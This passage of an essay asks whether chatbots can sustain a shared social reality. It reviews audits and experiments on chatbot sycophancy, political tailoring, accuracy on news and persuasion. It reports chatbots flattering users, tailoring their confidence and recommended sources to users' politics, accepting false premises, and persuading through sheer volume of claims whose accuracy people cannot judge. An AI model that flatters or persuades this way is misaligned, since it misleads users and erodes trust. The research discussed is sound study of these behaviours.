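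It is too early for good evidence on whether a child can absorb a world from a chatbot. OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, so the oldest children who have always lived with it are about four. Berger and Luckmann think that a child absorbs a world only from people with whom he identifies emotionally. By that standard, a program that answers questions about dinosaurs would not qualify, but a talking companion that a three-year-old loved might. They also think that parents filter the world for their children, so a chatbot could influence a child in a more ordinary way, through his parents. If a mother asks a chatbot why the sky is blue and passes on the answer, her child learns it from her.

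Collins worries about what a chatbot could teach in that position. He argues that people learn the difference between truth and lies in the family, whereas a language model learns from the internet and people try to correct its morals afterwards. He fears that people will align themselves with the models, when the models should be aligned with people. When he asked ChatGPT who he was, it credited him with six books. One had a mistake in its title and the wrong date, one apparently did not exist, and two had altered versions of other people's titles. Chatbots have become much more accurate since he published this in 2024, which weakens the example more than his concern.

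### Facts that other people collect

The last objection is that a chatbot derives all its credibility from journalism, science and reference works, because it depends on other people to collect its facts.

In a keynote at the Computation + Journalism Symposium at Northwestern University, Narayanan discussed how far people might come to rely on chatbots for facts. According to Lichtenberg's report, Narayanan argued that the view of chatbots as programs that merely predict the next word is out of date. They now combine a language model with tools that search the web, retrieve documents and analyse data, and blunders such as the advice to put glue on pizza have become rare. He expects people to eventually take "virtually all" plain factual questions, such as who is running for office, to chatbots, and thinks they may treat chatbots as a "truth oracle" in about a decade. He did not call this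 inevitable or good, and he reminded the audience that he had never worked in a newsroom.

*Arvind Narayanan says chatbots could become a 'truth oracle'* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes how Narayanan thinks this would change journalism. He sees the newsroom as a bundle of reporting, analysis, fact-checking and distribution that were combined through historical and economic accident. These functions were already separating before chatbots arrived, as specialised outlets such as Politico and Stat took on trade reporting, philanthropists increasingly paid for local and investigative work, and independent writers supplied more of the analysis. Chatbots would next take over answering plain factual questions, becoming people's source of common facts. Journalists would keep storytelling and contested questions, and would be open about the perspective from which they write.

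Recent events have tested Narayanan's own example of the kind of question he expects chatbots to settle. Shortly before the American midterm elections of November 2026, the *Washington Post* reported that an obscure website run by one person had become a key source for chatbots' answers about the election. Chua (2026), in *Where Truth Lies*, says that the site had no malicious intent and happened to suit the way language models take in information. But it contained errors, which chatbots repeated and the *Post*'s reporters exposed. ChatGPT cited the site much less after the *Post* raised the problem, and Copilot cited it less after the story ran, but Anthropic's citations increased.

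Chatbots could also weaken the institutions that supply their information. If AI summaries halve the clicks from a search, as in the Pew study, a publisher that got 40 percent of its readers from searches without summaries would lose a fifth of its audience once all those searches showed summaries. Toff (2026), in *Artisanal, organic, all-natural news*, points out that original reporting involves knocking on doors and persuading people to share what only they know. This is expensive, and he asks whether anyone will pay for it while language models repeat the results for free. The Reuters Institute's *Your AI butler will serve you “factslop”* predicts that AI will "starve" many of the institutions whose work the models take in.

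Narayanan explains why the market may not correct this, even though AI companies need accurate text. An AI company needs any one publisher less than publishers need the audience that chatbots can give them, and this can push licence fees below the value of the journalism. Each company would gain from well-funded reporting, but none has much reason to pay for it alone. Abu-Fadel reports that Narayanan calls the imbalance the "real crisis" and wants journalists to have a say in how AI companies shape their algorithms. He also suggests a political coalition that could support a tax on AI and social media companies.

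This evidence is not enough to support the forecast that chatbots will ruin journalism. News organisations had been losing readers and advertising for years before chatbots appeared, and a fall in clicks does not show how many reporters have lost their jobs because of AI.

The objection is also partly wrong about what chatbots borrow from journalism, which seems to be information more than credibility. *How Can You Trust the News?* (Battelle, 2026) cites a Reuters Institute survey in which only 37 percent of people worldwide, and 25 percent of Americans, trusted the news. A chatbot can hardly get much credibility from sources that most of its users distrust. Narayanan noted that the people who settle arguments on X by asking Grok are mostly conservatives with little trust in established media. They may accept a fact from Grok that they would reject in the newspaper that first reported it.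 If reporting declined, people might keep believing chatbots even as the answers got worse, since a plausibility structure can sustain a falsehood.

A chatbot can depend on others and still be part of a plausibility structure. The commuter's newspaper relied on forecasters for its weather reports and on employers for its job advertisements. But the newspaper did not take away the forecasters' income, and a chatbot that weakened its own sources would support a shared reality less reliably.

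### A structure or a part of one

Two of the objections defeat the strong claim. A chatbot's users cannot see one another agree, and they risk very little if they stop agreeing with it. Someone whose only support was a chatbot would therefore lack both the fellow believers who turn a private conviction into a reality and the embarrassment that suppresses doubts. A user deeply attached to a companion chatbot may be a partial exception, but a society of such pairs would have no shared reality.

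The objections about face-to-face talk, secondary socialization and borrowed facts only limit what a chatbot can contribute to a shared reality. They also apply to newspapers and schools, which evidently contribute a good deal.

The weaker claim still holds, but it is easy to satisfy, since even an elevator operator helps confirm a person's sense of reality. To matter much to a whole society, chatbots would have to provide a large share of this confirmation. They might if most people settled factual disputes by asking a chatbot and then relied on its answers when talking to each other.

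## Whether everyone gets the same answers

Chatbots could supply a large share of a society's everyday confirmation only if many of its members used them and got much the same answers. Many people do use them. IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026) reports that Adam Fry, who runs OpenAI's consumer products, said in early November 2026 that ChatGPT had reached 1.2 billion weekly users after adding 200 million in two months. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) cites a Google announcement that more than a billion people use the Gemini app every month.

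Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* that ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users in October 2025 were roughly 10 percent of the world's adults. At that ratio, 1.2 billion users would be about 15 percent. They also cite 2025 surveys in which 64 percent of American teenagers used chatbots and nearly one in three used them daily.

Much of this use is looking things up. Fry said that ChatGPT now handles about a fifth as many searches as Google, according to ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026). This is the company's own count, and it includes every question that makes ChatGPT search the web.

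People use chatbots much less for news than for facts in general. In the 2025 surveys, about one in ten American adults got news from chatbots at least sometimes, and 7 percent of news consumers worldwide did so weekly, rising to 15 percent of those under 25. These shares have probably grown since, along with the number of users, but they started far below the audience that American network news once had. Chatbots therefore meet the condition of continuity fairly well for facts in general but, so far, poorly for news.

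### What counts as the same answer

Suppose two neighbours ask a chatbot whether many illegal immigrants voted in the 2020 American election. It gives the first a plain no and suggests NPR. It tells the second that people have raised concerns but that investigations found no evidence of it, and suggests Fox News.

Two neighbours can get the same claim from a chatbot, but with different confidence and different recommended sources. Consensus depends most directly on the claim. But the neighbour who gets the less confident answer may feel free to keep wondering whether it is true, and the sources affect what each neighbour reads next. A test that compares only the claims, the confidence or the sources can easily find uniformity where a test of one of the others would find division.

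### An audit with simulated partisans

In *AI Pandering*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2026) tested all three levels. They had a DeepSeek model play users with five political identities, ranging from a populist right-wing activist to an anti-establishment left-wing one. Each identity came in a confrontational, a curious and a sympathetic version. In January and February 2026, these simulated users discussed immigration, elections and vaccines with ChatGPT (running GPT-4o) and Grok. The researchers repeated each combination 100 times.

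The simulated users never stated their ideology. They argued for their views to try to win the chatbot over, and ended the conversation with one codeword if they thought they had succeeded and another if they gave up. The researchers also measured how similar in meaning the two sides' messages were, compared with messages from separate conversations on the same topic.

*AI Pandering* reports that the chatbots moved towards the user's starting view in 60 to 90 percent of conversations. The simulated users were mostly pressing opinions and complaints, so this movement need not mean a separate reality for each user. The right-wing activist, for example, believed that people have a right to question official medical claims and that worries about ballot integrity are treated unfairly. A chatbot can agree with both points and still maintain that vaccines are safe and the 2020 election was secure.

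The researchers therefore also asked factual questions at the end of each session, while the chatbot could still draw on the whole conversation. When asked whether many illegal immigrants had voted in 2020, ChatGPT gave centrist and liberal users an explicit "no" more than 85 percent of the time, but gave extreme conservatives one only 60 to 70 percent of the time. The softer replies typically mentioned concerns or allegations before reporting that investigations had found no evidence. The gap was smaller for Grok, which gave an explicit "no" about 75 percent of the time to liberals and 65 percent of the time to extreme conservatives.

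The answers on the other two subjects barely varied with who was asking. ChatGPT practically always rejected the claim that vaccines do more harm than good, and both chatbots overwhelmingly attributed global warming to human activity. When asked to rate its confidence from 0 to 100, Grok averaged above 95 for every identity on the statement that vaccines do not cause autism. Its confidence that the 2020 election was secure varied more but stayed at roughly 80 or higher.

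The sources the chatbots recommended varied between users far more than the facts they gave. Extreme conservatives received 52 percent of Grok's recommendations of outlets that the ratings service AllSides places on the right, and extreme liberals received 2 percent. An even spread would have given each group 20 percent. ChatGPT also tailored its suggestions, but it offered liberal and centrist outlets more widely. Grok recommended the left-wing writer Naomi Klein almost exclusively to left-wing activists, and about two-thirds of ChatGPT's recommendations of George Orwell went to extreme conservatives. ChatGPT also suggested health-food restaurants to left-wing activists two to three times as often as to anyone else.

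### Would real users get the same treatment?

Bisbee and colleagues looked for similar behavior in WildChat, a public collection of about 838,000 English conversations that people had with ChatGPT through a free website. They listed 60 pairs of partisan terms, such as "illegal immigrant" and "undocumented worker", and scored each side of a conversation from −1 for entirely liberal wording to +1 for entirely conservative wording. They left out conversations in which the user asked for a particular political perspective.

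In 7,674 political conversations, ChatGPT scored an average of 0.32 points further to the right for each point further to the right the user scored. The difference was about the same when the researchers compared conversations on the same topic, and it rose to 0.42 points when they compared different conversations by the same person.

This is evidence that ChatGPT picks up users' political vocabulary outside the laboratory, but only weak evidence that it tailors facts to their politics. Anyone answering a question about "illegal immigrants" is likely to repeat the phrase, whatever else they say. The conversations also came from older models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. WildChat's users were mostly people keen to experiment with the technology, and the researchers found only three who explicitly called themselves conservative.

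The main audit has the opposite weakness. Its users expressed their politics more clearly and coherently than most people do, and kept at it for more messages than most people would, so Bisbee and colleagues treat their results as an upper limit on what ordinary users would experience. The audit also tested GPT-4o, which was an old model by then.

Timoneda's July 2026 experiment used newer models and a more ordinary conversation. In each of 7,500 conversations, a scripted user revealed a randomly assigned view over seven messages, asked a question and pressed twice for a direct answer. Two language models then scored the replies from 0 to 10, and a human coder checked a sample.

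On climate change, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, DeepSeek V4 Flash and a small Mistral model averaged at least 9.8 on a scale where 10 stood for the scientific consensus, with both strong sceptics and people who accepted the science. Google's small model Gemma also followed the science, but declined to take a position in nearly half of its replies to sceptics. All six models condemned Nazism to a user who sympathised with it.

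On climate, Grok 4.3 kept to the well-established facts much less reliably than the other five models. It averaged 9.6 when the user had revealed nothing and 6.8 with strong sceptics, and it sided outright with sceptics in about a quarter of its answers to them. So even when a fact is well established, the company has to train its model to keep to it.

The differences were much larger on abortion. On a scale where 10 meant legal in all cases, GPT-5.5 averaged 8.4 with strongly liberal users and 4.8 with strongly conservative ones. The other models declined to take a side in at least three-quarters of their answers, though not evenly across users. Claude took a position in 35 percent of its answers to strong conservatives but only 3 percent of its answers to everyone else, so an average across users would make it look neutral.

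Every model also adapted its answers to the user when the subject was pineapple on pizza. The models could therefore produce the answers people wanted to hear, but mostly did not do so about the climate. But these users were also scripted, and all wrote in English.

### How far different chatbots agree

Even if each chatbot treated all its users alike, disagreement between chatbots would still be an obstacle to a common set of facts. Suzgun and colleagues provide a way to estimate this disagreement for recent news. On each of 14 days in February 2026, they asked six chatbots the same multiple-choice questions about that day's BBC reports, 2,100 in all. Gemini 3 Flash answered 95.6 percent correctly and Grok 4 95.0 percent.

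Even if the two never erred on the same question, they gave the same correct answer to at least 90.6 percent of the questions. With Gemini 3 Pro at 93.7 percent and Claude 4.5 Sonnet at 90.4, all four agreed on the correct answer at least 74.7 percent of the time. The true figures are probably higher, since several chatbots tend to miss the same hard questions. But having five options to choose from helped the chatbots. In a one-day comparison, accuracy across the six fell from 87 percent to about 70 when they had to answer in their own words.

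Models also give similar answers to questions that have no single correct answer. *The One-Word Census* (2026) asked 105 models from more than twenty laboratories to name a tree, and 95 percent of the answers were "oak". Successive releases of GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen have given more conformist answers, while the latest generation of Claude has given less conformist ones.

Models also resemble each other in which sentences they select as important. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (Nakayashiki and Watanabe, 2026) compared the key sentences that people and models chose from the same documents. In a typical document of 70 sentences, two readers who chose 14 each had about four in common, while two models had nearly nine. Part of the overlap comes from where sentences stand in a text, but even with position accounted for, the more capable models agreed with each other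 far more than readers did. People who rely on chatbots to summarise long reports may therefore remember the same points, even if they use different companies' products.

Different chatbots flatter their users to a similar degree. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave people various decisions to discuss with a chatbot. The chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported what the person was already inclined to do. The researchers also sent the same opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies and found about the same amount of sycophancy on average, with no clear rise over time.

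Their sources are much less alike. Every question in Suzgun and colleagues' test came from a BBC article, but Grok cited the BBC in 28.5 percent of its answers, GPT-5 in 0.2 percent and Claude in none. The reason is probably more legal than editorial, because the BBC forbids AI companies to collect its pages without permission and some companies comply. Two people can therefore learn the same fact from different chatbots but end up reading different publications when they check it.

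### Language, memory and version

Kelsey Piper found much the same values in three chatbots whatever language she used, but other tests have found differences between languages. Timoneda cites a study by Urman and Makhortykh in which Bard, an early version of Google's chatbot, refused to answer 90 percent of questions about Vladimir Putin asked in Russian and only 19 percent of those asked in English. Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* that Bard also produced more false information about the Russian government in Russian and Ukrainian than in English.

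Suzgun and colleagues found a different kind of gap. The six chatbots averaged 79 percent on questions in Hindi and between 89 and 91 percent in the other five languages. They wrote Hindi fluently but tended to look things up in English, and they cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. For example, a BBC Hindi article reported that Indians made up 7 percent of the world's merchant sailors, but chatbots answered 10 to 12 percent, a figure from English-language sources. Chatbots from different companies often made the same mistake. The gap between languages is thus partly a result of the chatbots' shared reliance on English sources, which gives Hindi speakers the English-speaking internet's version of their own news.

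A chatbot's stored memory can let earlier conversations affect its answers in new ones. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) tested this by putting opinions typical of Republican or Democratic voters into ChatGPT's memory and custom instructions, then asking it eight questions about other subjects. The answers followed the politics ChatGPT could infer from those opinions. With no opinions stored, its answers were closest to those it gave left-leaning users. The test was very small, and its questions were more about priorities than facts, but the result suggests that an opinion a user shares on one subject can affect answers about another weeks later.

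A chatbot's answers can also change between versions. Timoneda had put the same abortion script to Grok 3 in February 2026, and compared the results with those from Grok 4.3 in July. Among strongly liberal users who got an answer, Grok 3's answers averaged 9.2, close to legal in all cases, while Grok 4.3's were between 3.9 and 4.7. When refusals are counted as neutral, the overall average moved only from 5.1 to 4.7. Nobody outside xAI can tell whether the company intended the change, though it has altered Grok on purpose at other times. Nobody can repeat the test either, because Grok 3 is no longer available. People who keep using the same chatbot have continuity of contact, but the model they are talking to may change within months.

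Chatbots from different companies also differ in their default answers. The Decoder reports that in the *Washington Post*'s test, GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80 percent of its answers to political questions, while Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93 percent.

### Why the findings are compatible

These results give some support both to Matthews, who expects common answers, and to Brady and Finkel, who expect tailored ones. How much the answers vary depends largely on the question. Most chatbots tell everyone the same thing about vaccines or the cause of global warming, but their answers about abortion and government priorities vary between chatbots and between users. Americans already disagreed about abortion, so tailored answers about it do less damage to a shared reality than tailored answers about the climate would.

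The 2020 election falls in between. Whether many illegal immigrants voted in it is a factual question with a well-supported answer. ChatGPT gave everybody that answer, but more hesitantly to the people most inclined to doubt it. A society most needs common answers on politically disputed facts like this one, and the audits found that confidence varied most on them.

The studies also differ in how much context the chatbot has about the user. Comparisons between chatbots mostly use a single question from an unknown user, while audits of tailoring use long conversations in which the user's politics are obvious. Burn-Murdoch's simulation included users with and without assigned beliefs, so it does not cleanly separate the two situations.

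A chatbot may tailor its answers even when users reveal nothing about themselves. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, argue that a model given a standard political questionnaire partly adapts its answers to the kind of person who would be asking. Some of the left-wing lean that audits report would then come from adapting to a presumed academic. If so, the default answer is tailored to the same presumed person each time, and these users still get the same answer as one another.

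Ghosh and colleagues argue that chatbots both confirm what users already believe and make opinions more uniform. They attribute both effects to a design in which one authoritative voice delivers a finished answer, and they would rather show users several voices at once. They are right that the two effects can coexist. For example, a chatbot could easily tell a conservative and a liberal, in nearly the same words, that each has a point, and then give them the same facts.

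Most chatbots agree on established facts well enough to meet the condition of consistency, and probably better than a random selection of acquaintances would. They do not meet it for political judgments. Grok's answers to climate sceptics also show that agreement on facts depends on each company's choices.

### When the news is breaking

A chatbot can help repair shared reality in a crisis by offering an explanation to anyone who asks, but it was not trained on events that happened an hour ago and has to find reports of them.

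*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports the largest test of chatbots on news, run by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed answers by ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. According to beSpacific's *Largest Study of Its Kind Shows AI Assistants Misrepresent News Content*, 45 percent of the answers misrepresented the news in some significant way, and 20 percent contained major inaccuracies, such as invented details or outdated information. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76 percent of its answers, largely because of poor sourcing.

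This was the second round of the research, and chatbots had improved somewhat since the BBC's own study of February 2025. The EBU said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. Suzgun and colleagues' results from February 2026 look far better, but they checked only whether a chatbot could pick out one fact, while the journalists judged whole answers, including their sources and tone. A chatbot could easily pick out the right fact and still give an answer that the journalists would fault. Suzgun and colleagues also tested newer models, which relied heavily on web search. Without it, accuracy fell by between 31 and 46 percentage points.

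People in a crisis often ask about rumours, so their questions may already contain a mistake. Suzgun and colleagues imitated this by slightly altering the facts in questions about real events. Chatbots that had answered 88 to 96 percent of the original questions correctly did so for only 19 to 70 percent of the altered ones, and the highest rate of accepting the false detail was 64 percent. This is a serious weakness in anything meant to repair a shared reality, because people who have heard different rumours will ask different questions and may each get some confirmation of what they heard.

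Chatbots can also give answers that are consistent with each other but include different details. Fox News asked ChatGPT and Claude the same question about Graham Platner, a Democrat campaigning in Maine who had written embarrassing posts on Reddit. ChatGPT described Republicans using the posts in attack advertisements, while Claude mentioned that Platner had once written that he had "become a communist". Fox News was looking for left-wing bias, which one example cannot establish, but readers of the two answers would have learned different things about the candidate.

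Grok named the wrong person as the hero of the shooting at Bondi Beach in Sydney in December 2025, but a few weeks later it agreed with its main rivals about the fatal shooting of Renee Good in Minneapolis. Video of the Minneapolis shooting spread quickly and many reporters examined it, whereas the false name from Sydney circulated before reliable reports were available. A chatbot that depends on searching the web is likely to be least reliable in the first hours after an event, when people most want to know what has happened.

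## Whether talking to a chatbot changes beliefs, and in which direction

Accurate, uniform answers from chatbots would do little for a shared reality if they didn't change what people believe. Berger and Luckmann's condition of weight concerns how much a conversation partner's word counts. Experiments can measure this for chatbots and show which way people's beliefs move. Because chatbots tend to favour users' existing views, many researchers expected conversations with them to move people's beliefs further apart.

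### Thirty decisions, with and without a chatbot

Conlon and Schwardmann ran the broadest test in March 2026, with about 1,500 American adults. Each participant made ten decisions from a set of thirty. Some had a correct answer, such as estimating a taxpayer's bill, and others depended on the participant's own values, such as how much of $3 to send to a stranger. After reading each problem, participants said which way they were leaning. In about a third of cases they decided at once, which showed what people would choose without help. In the rest they first talked with a chatbot for about three minutes. Half of these chatbots were ordinary, and the other half had instructions to help people feel confident in their leaning.

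Conlon and Schwardmann then compared the final choices of people who had leaned towards a high answer with those of people who had leaned towards a low one. Without a chatbot, the two groups' averages were 1.03 standard deviations apart (a standard deviation measures how widely the choices in a task spread). An ordinary chatbot narrowed this gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth, and both groups moved by similar amounts. The estimated gap narrowed in 25 of the 30 tasks. Only one task, which asked what people would pay for two bags of coffee, showed even marginal evidence that the gap had widened.

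The ordinary chatbot had this effect even though 62 percent of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. Someone inclined to send the stranger money heard mostly reasons to send it, but also a few reasons against it that she might not have thought of. Conlon and Schwardmann think this information outweighed the flattery. People's errors on the tasks with correct answers shrank by 0.12 standard deviations, which would not have happened if the chatbot had merely confused them.

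The more sycophantic version raised the supporting share to 77 percent. The distance between the two groups fell by only 0.03 standard deviations, too little to distinguish from no effect. Sycophancy therefore keeps people from converging, but even a large amount of it only cancelled the benefit of the information.

Few researchers predicted these results. Before seeing them, 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields forecast the outcome. About 85 percent correctly expected the chatbot to favour the user's side, but 82 percent expected the conversations to push people further apart. Only six expected both that an ordinary chatbot would draw choices together and that sycophancy would work against this.

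The figure of 0.22 probably overstates how much people's thinking changed. Three of the tasks offered only two options, and if nearly everyone who leans towards an option would choose it anyway, a conversation can do little except move some of them away from it. When Conlon and Schwardmann replaced those choices with participants' certainty about which option was right, the overall estimate fell to 0.13. Participants also did not become significantly less confident that the right answer lay on their own side. Most of the tasks were unfamiliar, and few people have much pride at stake in tasks such as estimating a tax. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy may do more harm where a decision involves someone's identity or ego.

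### Being told you are in the right

A quarrel with a friend is that kind of subject. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues first measured how often chatbots take the user's side. Eleven models endorsed what users had done 49 percent more often than people did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. Readers had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models endorsed the poster's behavior in 51 percent of cases.

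In the most realistic of three experiments, 800 people recalled a real conflict and discussed it for eight rounds with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of their conduct. On a seven-point scale, people whose conduct was endorsed rated themselves about one point more in the right than the others did, and half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75 percent of the disapproval group apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of the endorsement group.

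Everyone in these experiments received advice, so the one-point difference might arise because endorsement made people surer of themselves or because criticism made them less sure. Cheng and colleagues considered a neutral version, but found that people often read neutral replies as approval. The endorsing chatbot approved of users about as often as the leading commercial models do, so for most people endorsement is more usual than being told to apologise.

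Osler's argument about private matters helps explain why the chatbot could flatter users more easily here than in the thirty decisions. It had few facts to check the user's account of the quarrel against. Replies that endorsed the user were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which a mutual friend could have supplied.

### Politics, and why the experiments disagree

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on political opinions with 3,285 people. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the first experiment, in which Americans talked about gun control with GPT-4o. The chatbot was instructed to validate their views, instructed to challenge them, or given no special instructions. A control group talked with it about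 owning cats and dogs.

*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that a validating chatbot made people's attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and their certainty 4.04 points higher, while a challenging one made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme. If people on both sides became 2.68 points more extreme, the gap between them would grow by about 5 points. But GPT-4o without special instructions did not significantly increase extremity, though the researchers had predicted it would.

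The three studies look contradictory until their comparisons are set side by side.

| Study | Chatbot | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Ordinary | No conversation | Choices 0.22 standard deviations closer |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Told to build confidence | No conversation | No significant change |
| Rathje and colleagues | Ordinary | A chat about pets | No significant rise in extremity |
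| Rathje and colleagues | Told to validate | A chat about pets | Attitudes 2.68 points more extreme |
| Cheng and colleagues | Endorsing | A disapproving chatbot | About one point more "in the right", out of seven |

An ordinary chatbot did not significantly polarize people in either study that compared it with a control. Only a chatbot given deliberate instructions made political attitudes more extreme, and even those instructions did not have that effect on less charged decisions. The result on quarrels does not contradict this, because it comes from a comparison with criticism rather than with a control. The studies also measured different outcomes. A rating of gun control or of one's own conduct is closer to a belief than the amount of money someone sends a stranger, which can fall a little without any change of mind.

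Rathje and colleagues' third experiment tested the effects of facts and validation separately. When chatbots supplied facts, the validating one left people with more extreme views than the challenging one. When they only agreed or disagreed, there was no difference. Validation mainly affected how much people enjoyed the conversation. Conlon and Schwardmann similarly found that the balance of arguments predicted people's choices better than flattery did. A chatbot that praises everyone should therefore do little damage to a consensus if it gives them all the same facts, but one that selects facts to suit each user could do a good deal, even without praise.

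This makes it important that people hear the other side's arguments, and two smaller experiments suggest that they respond to them. In *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to argue about a political issue with a chatbot that took the opposite position. Some defended their own view and others played devil's advocate. Classroom research had suggested that devil's advocates would moderate more, but the people who defended their own view, and so read the chatbot's arguments against it, moved further towards the other side. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) likewise found the largest shifts of opinion among people whose chatbot had opposed them, though only 83 people took part.

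People may not choose such chatbots. Cheng and colleagues' participants rated endorsing replies higher and said they were more likely to come back for them, and Rathje and colleagues' participants thought the validating chatbot was unbiased and the challenging one highly biased. But Conlon and Schwardmann found that people considered the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. Evidently, people prefer agreement to criticism but don't always want more agreement. This is some evidence against Brady and Finkel's forecast that competition for attention will keep making chatbots more flattering, although three-minute chats in a paid study cannot show what keeps people using a chatbot for months.

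### When a chatbot has instructions to persuade

None of the ordinary chatbots was trying to persuade anyone. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested chatbots that were instructed to do so. People in the United Kingdom rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, then discussed it by text with either a chatbot or a human persuader. The human persuaders included ordinary survey workers, the winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for weeks and could win up to £1,000.

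The chatbots moved people's views about 13 points more than a chat about an unrelated subject did, and the debaters moved them 8.3 points. None of the 318 estimates for individual human persuaders exceeded the chatbots' average. After the debaters spent eight hours with a tool that showed them what the chatbot would have written in their place, their effect rose only to 9.7 points, a change that could have been due to chance. Among people who initially opposed a policy, 48 percent supported it after talking with a chatbot.

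The chatbots were more persuasive than the coached debaters because they wrote more. They produced 294 words per reply almost instantly, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held a chatbot to human length and speed, its advantage disappeared. The unrestricted chatbots made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted one made about 12. Across all the conditions, the number of claims predicted persuasion very closely, and better than the number of accurate claims did. People could barely tell whether a partner was making things up. A chatbot can therefore persuade people whether or not its claims are accurate, and their accuracy depends on the companies that build it.

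Berger and Luckmann thought that what people say carries weight because of their closeness, numbers or recognised standing. A stranger making many claims is a different source of influence, and the experiments suggest that standing matters less than one might think. In one of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people read the same reply about a quarrel, labelled as written by either a human or an AI. They trusted it more when they thought a person had written it, but it affected their judgment of the quarrel just as much when they thought an AI had.

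Hackenburg and colleagues tested only persuaders who were strangers to the people they talked to, and they note that existing relationships can make messages unusually effective. Their results therefore show that a chatbot can be more persuasive than a stranger, even a champion debater, in a text conversation, but not that it can be more persuasive than a best friend or a wife, whose opinions Berger and Luckmann thought counted most.

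### What remains after a week, a month or most of a year

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (*Science*, 2024) found that dialogues with a chatbot reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories, and that the reduction lasted throughout the two months they followed participants. OpenAI's earlier tests had suggested that talking to a chatbot has little lasting effect. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports an effect on party preferences of only 0.8 percent a week after a spoken conversation.

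Later studies of political opinion have found that effects last but shrink. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), between 36 and 42 percent of the immediate effect remained after a month. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again, five to ten months after the conversations, and 2,782 rated their attitudes. The chatbots' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, about a seventh of the original. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

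Behavior showed the same pattern. In a separate experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to a chatbot raised the average gift by 21 pence, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence. About four and a half months later, when participants made a new decision about giving, neither effect was detectable.

Changes in feelings about political opponents may fade even faster. Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, had 1,983 Americans talk with a chatbot that presented itself as a Democrat or a Republican and either shared or opposed their view on an issue. Talking with a chatbot from the other party that agreed with them made people warmer towards that party, without changing their own positions. After a month, nearly all the differences between the groups had gone,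 except that people who had talked with a chatbot from their own party that disagreed with them still saw themselves as further from their party.

Two small studies of moral judgment found less fading. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), which had about fifty participants, the chatbot's influence was at least as large two weeks later as at first. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) compared a chatbot that argued from moral rules with one that argued from consequences. Both chatbots' effects were still present after two weeks, and only the shift towards rules had weakened. Two weeks is a short time, though, and with samples this small, chance could have strongly affected the results.

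The theory would predict this fading. A single conversation is like a Catholic's one visit to church in a year among unbelievers, because everyone he meets afterwards supports a different view. Or people may simply forget most of 37 claims made in a quarter of an hour. Either way, someone who asks a chatbot about the same subject every week is in a different position from someone who did so once for a survey. *Talk2AI* (2026) has begun to collect evidence on repeated conversations by having people discuss one topic with the same model over four weeks. It notes that many earlier studies measured attitudes only once, right after a single exposure.

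### The case for small effects

Brendan Nyhan, Jennifer Pan, Alexandra Siegel and Yamil Velez argue in *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* that fears about AI's effect on public opinion are likely exaggerated. They expect AI mostly to reinforce people's existing habits. Someone who avoided political news before chatbots will presumably not start asking for it now, so persuasive answers would not reach them.

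Hackenburg and colleagues found the largest effects, but their study also provides some of the best reasons for this caution. Participants were paid, and a typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. Campaigns would struggle to get that much attention from voters. Messages differ far more in how often people encounter them than in how persuasive they are, so a mediocre argument can matter more than a brilliant one if many more people hear it.

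The argument works better against propaganda than against chatbots as a common reference. A propaganda campaign has to find and keep an audience, whereas people who consult a chatbot already want an answer. They also ask about medicine, money and the law, where their news habits matter little. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* also predicts exceptions, with the greatest political effects where AI helps less capable actors monitor people or produce content, and where a state that controls AI development builds its preferred narratives into the technology.

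Small effects could add up, depending on how often people return to the chatbot, how much of each effect lasts, and whether the chatbot shifts its users' beliefs in the same direction.

### Ten conversations with invented numbers

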